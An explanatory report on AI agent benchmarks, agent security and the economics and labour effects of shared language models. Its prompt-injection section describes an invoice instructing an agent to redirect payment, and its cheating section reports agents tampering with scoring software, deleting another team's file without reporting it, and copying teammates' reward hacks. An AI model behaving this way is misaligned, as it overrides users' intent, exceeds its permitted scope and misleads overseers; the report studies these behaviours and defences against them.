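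GPT-4o was between these extremes. It completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have nearly always completed some tasks. It averaged only 35.2% on the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure of consistency. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, the score is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On Princeton HAL's airline page, the most accurate agent completed 58.8% of tasks and had a consistency of 0.62. The least accurate agent completed 21.3% but had a consistency of 0.72, probably because it failed the same tasks repeatedly. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability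 had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness to changed conditions and the agent's ability to predict its own failures.

### Scores on MCP-Atlas

When Bandi and colleagues tested 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 62.3%. Gemini 3 Pro passed 54.1% of the tasks and GPT-5 passed 44.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the lowest, at 7.2% and 3.4%.

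Scores have since risen to 88.1%, but part of the increase comes from changes to the test. In April 2026, Scale AI, the company that created MCP-Atlas, improved the judge and made the host program retry after temporary tool errors. It also replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls, then rescored the models on its leaderboard.

| Model | Pass rate in the paper | Pass rate with the new method |
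|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 88.1% |

Under the new method, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.5 points higher and Gemini 3 Pro scored 16.2 points higher, which put Gemini slightly ahead. Muse Spark 1.1, measured the same way, beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 18.3 points. That is a large improvement, but smaller than the 25.8-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.5's score in the paper. The margins of error for the top models are about 2 points, so their exact order is uncertain. The breakdown of failures also comes from the older models. The best models now fail about an eighth of the tasks, and the causes of those failures may be quite different.

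### Why scores are hard to compare

A benchmark score depends on the host program as well as the model. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, OpenAI's o4-mini on a high reasoning setting has two entries, with scores of 56% and 18%, probably because they used different host programs. The lower-scoring entry also cost more, at $20.57 for all 50 tasks compared with $11.36. Host programs can also inflate scores. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed the results of a host program whose worked examples included tasks from the test.

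In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the Berkeley leaderboard, adding a few sentences of advice to the instructions raised a model's score far more than training did. A company choosing a model would learn more by running its own tasks in its own host program than by comparing published scores that differ by a few points.

The tasks can be faulty too. According to Princeton HAL, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory rules. An agent that handled every sound task correctly and failed all the faulty ones would score 52%. The maintainers now mark the original τ-bench as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* page. A 2025 successor added telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, and a March 2026 version corrected earlier tasks and added banking tasks.

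### Prompt injection

An attacker can also cause failures through prompt injection, which is deliberately writing text that will make a model act against its user's wishes. The attack is indirect if the text is in something the agent retrieves. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as sources of such text.

An agent that pays a company's invoices might receive one containing an instruction to send the money to a new bank account. The model predicts its next tokens from a context that includes both the user's request and the invoice, so it has to work out from the text which instructions to follow. Ordinary software can be designed to avoid this problem by keeping commands separate from data. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a tool's result, but it does not guarantee that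 the model will ignore them.

The danger comes from combining untrusted text with the ability to act. An agent that obeys a malicious web page could make a payment or send private files to the attacker, while a model without tools could only write a bad answer. In 2025, a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, let attackers extract data without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

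The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time. The Decoder, a news site, shows an injection that led an agent to open another patient's medical record without permission.

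In a similar contest in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least. These figures don't separate injections from jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. The contests also used different models and attacks, so the slightly lower rate isn't good evidence that defences have improved.

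Training can block most of the injections in a company's own tests. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones, according to Cross. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because an attacker can try many times. If 2.87% of attacks succeed and the attempts are independent, 24 attempts have about an even chance of at least one success:

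1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50

Repeated attacks are much more effective against weaker models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time with 15 attempts. If that is the chance of at least one success, and the attempts are independent, each attempt succeeds about 17% of the time. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in the same test.

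Training agents on more prompt injection attacks doesn't always make them harder to hijack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports one case where it made them easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A model trained on such a collection might learn to recognise that attack without learning to ignore instructions from untrusted sources in general.

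A more dependable defence is to limit what the agent can do, because this works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. If an agent can't change a supplier's bank details and can pay only the accounts on file, an instruction in an invoice can't redirect the money. The drawback is that a person has to update the details whenever a supplier changes banks. Asking a person to approve each payment is more flexible, but it takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people may stop reading requests that they nearly always approve.

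Separate software can also scan tool results for hidden instructions before the model reads them. This adds computation to every call and produces false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and the scanner flags 1% of the harmless ones (both figures are invented). Even if the scanner catches every attack, someone has to deal with about 100 false alarms for each real one.

### Agents that cheat

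An agent can also cheat by appearing to complete a task while breaking the rules or defeating the task's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to catch by checking results because the result often passes the check.

Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the software that scores the task and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario described by Faisal, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

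| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, and it isn't simply a difference between companies, since the two Google models have rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. The rates don't measure the share of ordinary office tasks on which an agent would cheat, which depends on how often those tasks offer a shortcut and how closely someone checks the work.

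UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a language model that detects cheating by reading the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and flagging steps outside the permitted scope. Because this monitor misses some cases, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

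Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it. A host program that runs a team of agents may therefore need to remove rejected work from the shared record before other agents see it.

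## What follows when many applications share one model

Training a large language model costs the same whether one application uses it or a million do. Adding the trained model to one more application costs far less. A developer connects the model to the tools it needs, tests it and pays a fee per use. Companies can therefore automate tasks that would never have justified building a separate system. But the applications also share the model's mistakes and outages, and they all depend on the same supplier.

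### The cost of one more application

Suppose a company wants to automate ten office tasks, each done a million times over the life of the software. It could commission ten specialised systems for $2 million each and run them at half a cent per use. Or it could connect ten applications to a general model for $150,000 each, including testing, and pay the model's maker 2 cents per use. All these figures are invented.

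| | Ten separate systems | Ten applications on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Building or connecting | 10 × $2,000,000 = $20,000,000 | 10 × $150,000 = $1,500,000 |
| Ten million uses | 10,000,000 × $0.005 = $50,000 | 10,000,000 × $0.02 = $200,000 |
| Total | $20,050,000 | $1,700,000 |

An application built on the shared model costs about a twelfth as much in total as a specialised system, although each use costs four times as much. The lower total matters most for small tasks. If automating a task saves $500,000, a specialised system costing $2,005,000 would lose money, while an application costing $170,000 would leave a gain of $330,000.

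For a very common task, the specialised system is cheaper. The shared model costs 1.5 cents more per use, so after about 123 million uses the extra cost cancels out the $1.85 million saved at the start. Above that volume, a company may do better with a small model for a single job, such as FunctionGemma, which turns requests into phone commands.

The table leaves out the cost of training the general model, because the company pays for it only through the fee. Suppose training cost $500 million and 1 cent of each fee goes towards it. The model's maker then needs 50 billion uses to recover the money, or 5,000 customers like this one, so training a general model would be a very bad investment for a single company with ten tasks.

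Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Its revenue has since grown to an annual rate above $47 billion, but it also has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. About 80% of these can't be cancelled or must be paid however little customers use its models. Such a company has a strong reason to get its model into as many applications as possible.

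Connecting a model isn't always cheap. Anthropic has committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers who will help customers build applications, according to Peterson. That suggests many companies can't easily do this work alone.

### General-purpose technologies and the productivity J-curve

In *General Purpose Technologies*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) describe these technologies as spreading through many sectors, continually improving, and making it easier for the sectors that use them to innovate. The steam engine and the electric motor are standard examples.

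In this theory, better models make it worth developing more applications, and more applications make it worth improving the models. But neither model makers nor application developers receive the full benefit of their investment. A firm that finds a good use for a model in accounting gives the model's maker a reason to improve it. The improvement also helps hospitals and law firms, but they don't pay that firm for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both sides tend to invest too little and too late.

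The gains can also be slow to appear because users have to change how they work. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) showed how this distorts economic statistics. Suppose ten clerks process 100,000 invoices a year. Their company buys an AI system, and two of the clerks spend a year correcting supplier records and rewriting the approval rules. The other eight process 80,000 invoices, so measured output per clerk falls from 10,000 to 8,000. The corrected records and new rules are valuable, but the statistics don't count them as output.

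The next year, all ten clerks process invoices again and get through 130,000, so measured output per clerk rises to 13,000. This overstates how much more efficient the company has become, because part of the gain is a return on the earlier year's uncounted work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in a J shape. After adjusting for such uncounted investment in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

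Rock, who co-wrote a well-known study of language models and jobs, told Knowledge at Wharton that these models meet all the criteria for a general-purpose technology. There is strong evidence that they keep improving. Scores on MCP-Atlas, for example, have risen a lot, even allowing for the changes to the test.

The evidence that language models have spread through many sectors is mixed. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks in a sample of conversations with its chatbot from November 2025, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations. Among businesses using the model through its API, the top ten made up 32%, and nearly half of all use was for computing and mathematical tasks, far more than for any other kind of work.

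Experiments inside companies support the idea that the gains from a model depend on the systems and people around it. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues) reports on an online retailer that added generative AI to seven parts of its business in 2023 and 2024. The effect on sales ranged from zero to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much the AI added to what was already there. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot, workers with the assistant spent less time on email but no less in meetings. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening meetings requires their colleagues to change too.

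In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas finds that studies of particular tasks mostly show gains, while statistics for the whole economy don't yet clearly show them. The J-curve would explain this, but so would gains that are too small or too narrow to matter. A delay alone is therefore weak evidence for the J-curve. Better evidence would be heavy spending on data and reorganisation now, followed by larger gains at the firms that spent the most.

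### Where people meet the model

The least disruptive way to embed a model is to add it to software that people already use. Copilot, for example, summarises emails and drafts text inside Microsoft's office programs, so workers don't have to copy anything into a separate chatbot. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) lists ten established software companies, including Adobe, Salesforce and Duolingo, that announced charges for AI or new prices because of it between 2023 and 2026. The list includes only companies that made such announcements, so it doesn't show how common the announcements are.

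Businesses can also call a model from their own software through an API, often without anyone reading each exchange. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, most API use was automated, meaning the model did the task with little human involvement. On its chatbot, 45% of conversations were automated, and in 52% people worked through the task with the model or used it to learn. Office and administrative work rose three percentage points in three months, to 13% of API use. Anthropic takes this to mean that businesses are automating routine work such as scheduling and document processing. The figures cover only customers who buy directly from Anthropic and are a year old.

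The software around a model affects how much people delegate to it. In a later report, Anthropic rated the model's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its chatbot and its office agent, Cowork. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chatbot or Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, so Claude Code users' choice of stronger models can't explain all of it. The kind of person who uses a coding agent may also explain part of the gap.

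Personal agents connect a model to one person's accounts. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada after a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many people regularly let Muse act for them. Prompt injection is a particular risk for personal agents because they can spend the user's money.

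Total use has grown very quickly. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and 3,200 trillion in May 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Useful work has probably grown less, because an agent's host program resends much of the same text at every step.

### Replacing software or becoming part of it

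A general model with the right connectors can do some of the work that companies now buy specialised software to do. Investors reacted to this possibility after Anthropic released plugins on January 30, 2026, that adapted Cowork to fields such as law, finance and sales. CNN (2026) reported that on February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell 15.83%, their largest one-day drop on record. LegalZoom, an online legal service, lost 19.68%, and the financial data company FactSet lost 10.51%. An index of large US software and services companies lost $830 billion in market value in a week, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

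Some of the same companies soon became suppliers to the product that had frightened their investors. On February 24, Anthropic announced new Cowork connectors, including ones for LegalZoom and FactSet. Shares in several software and data companies rose that day, as Benzinga's *Anthropic's 'Cowork' Update Ignites Enterprise Software Stock Rally* (2026) describes. An agent can fetch FactSet's figures through a connector, so FactSet can still sell its data even if fewer people open its own program.

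Whether a model replaces a product or uses it probably depends on what the product contains. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists Grammarly, the homework service Chegg and the programming forum Stack Overflow among the businesses most at risk. A model can correct grammar or explain an equation from its parameters alone, so it doesn't need to call another company's tool. It can't produce today's share prices or a company's own sales records that way. The owners of such data can charge for access, although a company that used to sell a whole program may earn less when that program becomes one of an agent's many tools.

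Software companies that charge for each user may lose revenue even when their software does as much work as before. If one agent does the searches that five employees used to do, their employer may cancel four subscriptions. Some customers may also use AI to write their own replacements for the software. CNN quotes analysts who doubted that this would happen soon, including one at Barclays who didn't expect general models to match specialist expertise. The analyst Dan Ives told Good Morning America that companies with thousands of employees and established processes can't switch to an AI model overnight.

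Share prices reflect what investors expect, and a fall over a few days may be due more to panic than to lost sales. Comparing firms is more informative. *Generative AI Product Displacement Risk* (Green, Li and Papanikolaou, 2026) found that firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of the Cowork plugins, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). Investors therefore seem to have distinguished between firms by how easily software could deliver their products, but the result doesn't show that those firms later lost customers.

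Companies that build on a model can also compete with its maker. Claude Code competes with Cursor, Replit and other coding tools that use Anthropic's models through its API. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this situation mathematically and concludes that a supplier may come to give its own product better service than it gives its rivals. The paper bases this prediction on incentives and doesn't show that Anthropic has favoured Claude Code.

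### Shared mistakes

According to the same paper, Anthropic's share of business API use is 32%, OpenAI's is 25% and Google's is 20%. If three companies supply more than three quarters of the market, many seemingly separate applications must run on the same few models. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy all of it.

Suppose ten companies use software that misses 5% of forged invoices. If the ten systems make independent mistakes, a forgery that fools one has only a 5% chance of fooling the next. If all ten run on one model, a forgery that exploits a weakness of that model may fool them all. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, but a shared weakness is far more useful to a criminal, who can find it once and use it against all ten companies. Similarly, a prompt injection that works on one application may work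 on others that share its model.

A shared system can make decisions worse even if it is more accurate than what it replaced. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with its own staff or with a more accurate shared algorithm, and each has an incentive to use the algorithm. If both use it, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, and neither firm's staff has a chance to spot a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated. Under some conditions, the two firms together hire worse people than if both had relied on their own staff.

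This result is theoretical, and how much it matters depends on how similar the applications' mistakes are. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. For systems that shared an underlying model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. Two applications with different instructions and tools may therefore share fewer mistakes than one would expect from their common model.

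Buying from different suppliers doesn't fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than its accuracy alone would suggest.

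Sharing a model makes mistakes easier to repair, because a correction reaches every application at once. But an update can also break applications that worked before. Even a new conversation layout changed the scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so developers have to test their applications again whenever the model changes.

### Outages

Suppose ten systems are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of one another. All ten will be working about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but they will almost never all fail together. If they instead run on one model that is unavailable 1% of the time, all ten will work 99% of the time and fail together the remaining 1%.

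A shared model is better for a process that needs every system, since the process then works 99% of the time instead of 90%. It is worse for a company that relies on one system to cover for another, or on staff who can take over one failed task but not ten. Other companies using the model lose it at the same time, so when an employer looks for temporary help, its competitors may be looking too.

### Prices and dependence on a supplier

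A company that builds on someone else's model has little control over the price. In the example of ten applications, doubling the fee to 4 cents would add $200,000 to a bill of $1.7 million, which is unwelcome but manageable. For an application with 100 million uses, the same increase would add $2 million.

Model makers need much more revenue than they have now. Peterson calculates that to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion by selling access to its models, OpenAI would have to raise its annual revenue from about $24 billion to $1.32 trillion in ten years. This assumes that investors require a 15% return and that 25% of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow. If investors required 10% and 40% of revenue became free cash flow, $347 billion would be enough. OpenAI could get there by selling far more at low prices, so fees won't necessarily rise, but today's prices aren't necessarily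 a good guide to those of the 2030s.

Political disputes can also interrupt supply. The US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The two sides went to court. A contractor that had built its software on Anthropic's models could have lost government business over a dispute it had no part in.

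Models with downloadable weights reduce some of these risks. A company can run its own copy, so the maker can't raise the price or switch it off. But many of the best of these models are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report calling their use by American companies a security risk. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the examples. The chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

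### How easily companies can switch

Other evidence suggests switching is easy. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 models through one API. The average account used more than five models, and 70% used models from at least two providers. Peterson also notes that many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contract, so they can leave if the price rises.

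OpenRouter's users also seem to choose models by price. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues report that in a sample of its traffic from June to October 2026, models with downloadable weights handled 69% of the tokens but received 25% of the spending. Tokens from closed models therefore cost almost seven times as much on average. Many users presumably send routine work to cheap models and save the expensive ones for harder tasks.

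But people choose OpenRouter largely because it makes switching easy, and many of them are developers, so they aren't typical. Most companies can easily change the model's name in their software, and MCP lets the new model use the same tools, but the instructions and safeguards they refined for the old model may not suit the new one. Performance also depends on the host program, as Princeton HAL's airline results suggest, so companies have to test the new model in their own software.

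Suppose it costs $50,000 to retest each of the ten applications in the earlier example, and a rival model charges 1 cent per use instead of 2. Switching all ten costs $500,000 and saves $100,000 for every ten million uses, so the company recovers the cost only after 50 million uses. It would switch only its busiest applications. If a new law banned its current model, the company would have to retest every application. Retesting ten might take a few months, but a large company with hundreds could well need the years that the House report predicts.

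## How much work comes within reach of software built on a model

A shared model makes it cheaper to automate a task, but only if software built on the model can do the task well enough. Researchers estimate how much work meets that condition either by judging which tasks in each occupation a model could speed up, or by giving models real work and having people grade the results. Predictions from the first method suggest that software built on language models could speed up most of the tasks in nearly half of US jobs. But in a trial on freelance projects in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard.

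### The exposure rubric

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues made the best-known prediction in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They call a task exposed if access to a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They count quality as equal if the recipient wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Exposed tasks include those a model might take over and those a person would still do, but faster.

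Each task gets one of three labels:

- E0: a model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, could halve the time.
- E2: the model alone couldn't halve the time, but additional software built on it could.

Drafting a letter is probably E1, while entering an invoice in a ledger is probably E2 because it requires tools. Eloundou and colleagues write that GPT-4 doesn't know what time it is, but "it's easy enough to give it a watch". E2 also covers software that generates or interprets images, so it doesn't measure only tool calls.

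The tasks came from O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 of them across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 labelled them separately. The researchers then calculated three measures of each occupation's exposure:

- E1 is the share of tasks exposed to the model alone, and serves as a lower bound.
- E1 + 0.5 × E2 counts the E2 tasks at half weight, because someone still has to invest in the software.
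- E1 + E2 is an upper bound, which assumes that all the useful software gets built.

Here is how the rubric might apply to a clerk who handles invoices. The ten tasks and their labels are invented.

| Task | Label |
|---|---|
| Write to suppliers about missing details | E1 |
| Translate suppliers' emails | E1 |
| Convert foreign invoices at today's rate | E2 |
| Enter amounts in the ledger | E2 |
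| Match invoices to purchase orders | E2 |
| Send reminders for overdue approvals | E2 |
| Prepare the monthly payments report | E2 |
| Settle disputes with suppliers in person | E0 |
| Open and scan paper post | E0 |
| Train new clerks at their desks | E0 |

Two of the job's ten tasks are E1 and five are E2. If all the tasks count equally, the first measure is 2/10 = 20%, the second is (2 + 0.5 × 5)/10 = 45%, and the third is (2 + 5)/10 = 70%. The job is more than half exposed only under the third measure.

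The measures count tasks, not hours, so a figure of 70% doesn't mean that the clerk could save 70% of the week, or even half of that. If the seven exposed tasks take up half of the clerk's time, doing them in half the time would free a quarter of the week.

### The estimates

The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* estimates that roughly 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone. Current and likely future software raises that share to just over 46%. Nearly all of the predicted effect therefore depends on what developers build around the model. The invented clerk's job passes 50% only with that software.

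The abstract of the 2023 preprint gives different figures: 15% of all tasks are within reach of the model alone, and 47% to 56% are within reach of the model with additional software. These are shares of tasks, so the 47% does not measure the same thing as the 46% of jobs. The preprint also gives the widely quoted estimate that 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half exposed. That estimate uses the middle measure, which counts E2 tasks at half weight.

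Some of the same researchers later applied the occupation scores to 7,894 publicly traded US firms. They multiplied the number of workers a firm has in each occupation by that occupation's exposure. At the average firm, 17% of workers' tasks are exposed to the model alone, and 47% are exposed by the middle measure. The table compares these estimates.

| Estimate | Model alone | With software at half weight | With software at full weight |
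|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with over half their tasks exposed (*Science*) | 1.8% | – | just over 46% |
| Workers with at least half their tasks exposed (preprint, human ratings) | 3% | – | up to 49% |
| All tasks (preprint, human ratings) | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| Tasks at the average listed firm | 17% | 47% | 77% |

Listed firms have more exposed work than the economy as a whole, at least by the two measures that include software. Technology firms are among the most exposed, and large firms are more exposed than small ones. Better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. In the preprint, 76.5% of interpreters' and translators' tasks are exposed to the model alone, and 100% of tax preparers' tasks are exposed when software is counted in full.

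The labels are easier to trust for the larger number, which covers models with software, than for the number covering the model alone. When deciding whether a task was exposed at all, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 82% of tasks, against about 50% expected by chance. When deciding whether the model alone was enough, they agreed on about 81%, but each put only about 15% of tasks in that group, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Even where they agreed, they could have made the same mistakes.

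The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't know the jobs. They often labelled a general activity without seeing which occupation it belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, applies both to online merchants, who need only a computer, and to casino cashiers, who hand over money in person. Barbers had fairly high exposure in the results. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis would largely fail if jobs can't be broken down into separate tasks.

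The ratings also date from 2023, when the researchers had models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation in mind. Much of the software they had to imagine then now exists. A chatbot with web search and a connector to the company's ledger can attempt many of the tasks that counted as E2, so the line between E1 and E2 is less clear than it was.

### What exposure leaves out

Exposure is an estimate of what is technically possible, and firms may be slow to adopt the technology. The study of listed firms found wide gaps between exposure and reported adoption. Surveys of managers can miss employees who use chatbots on their own initiative, which may explain part of the gap. The human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits at the same time.

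Cost can limit automation more than ability does. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices continue to fall at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Language models cost far less to run than robots, so price is a weaker barrier for them. Their main expense is often the time a person spends checking their work.

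The rubric assumes the software is reliable, because a rater who labels a task E2 imagines software that works. Real agents make mistakes, which compound over a long task. Exposure scores also don't account for how many more invoices a company processes once processing gets cheaper, so even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't predict how many clerks the company will employ.

### GDPval

Trials assess finished work rather than what a rater imagines a model could do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, tested models on tasks based on what professionals had produced in their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and accountants, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The researchers chose occupations with high total pay in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital.

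Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which. They made nine comparisons per task for each model, and a comparison took more than an hour.

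The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. But the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they may sometimes have recognised a model by its style or, with Grok, because its output occasionally included its name.

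Scores on GDPval rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and an update to the paper's results puts the top model at roughly 74%. The models do this work as agents. In a September 2026 run of GDPval tasks by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 60.

A high win rate doesn't save as much time as one might expect, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

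M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time for review, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%, which gives

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way would save only 11% of the expert's time. The expert would have lost time by using GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time. A model as fast as GPT-5 has to win in about 28% of cases to save any time, and in about 78% to halve the time, which is the threshold in the exposure rubric. The best scores since then are close to 78%, though that figure assumes that review still takes as long.

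This calculation is too harsh in one way, because an expert would often fix a weak draft instead of starting again. When other experts looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. But the formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes when the reviewer misses them.

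### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, made up of whole projects that freelancers had completed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, developed the index with Scale AI. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, 3D models, data analysis and simple video games. On average, freelancers spent 28.9 hours on a project and charged $633, though the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200.

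The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, partly because most of the early attempts were obviously bad.

The best agent in the first round, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Across all the agents, nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. For example, one video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

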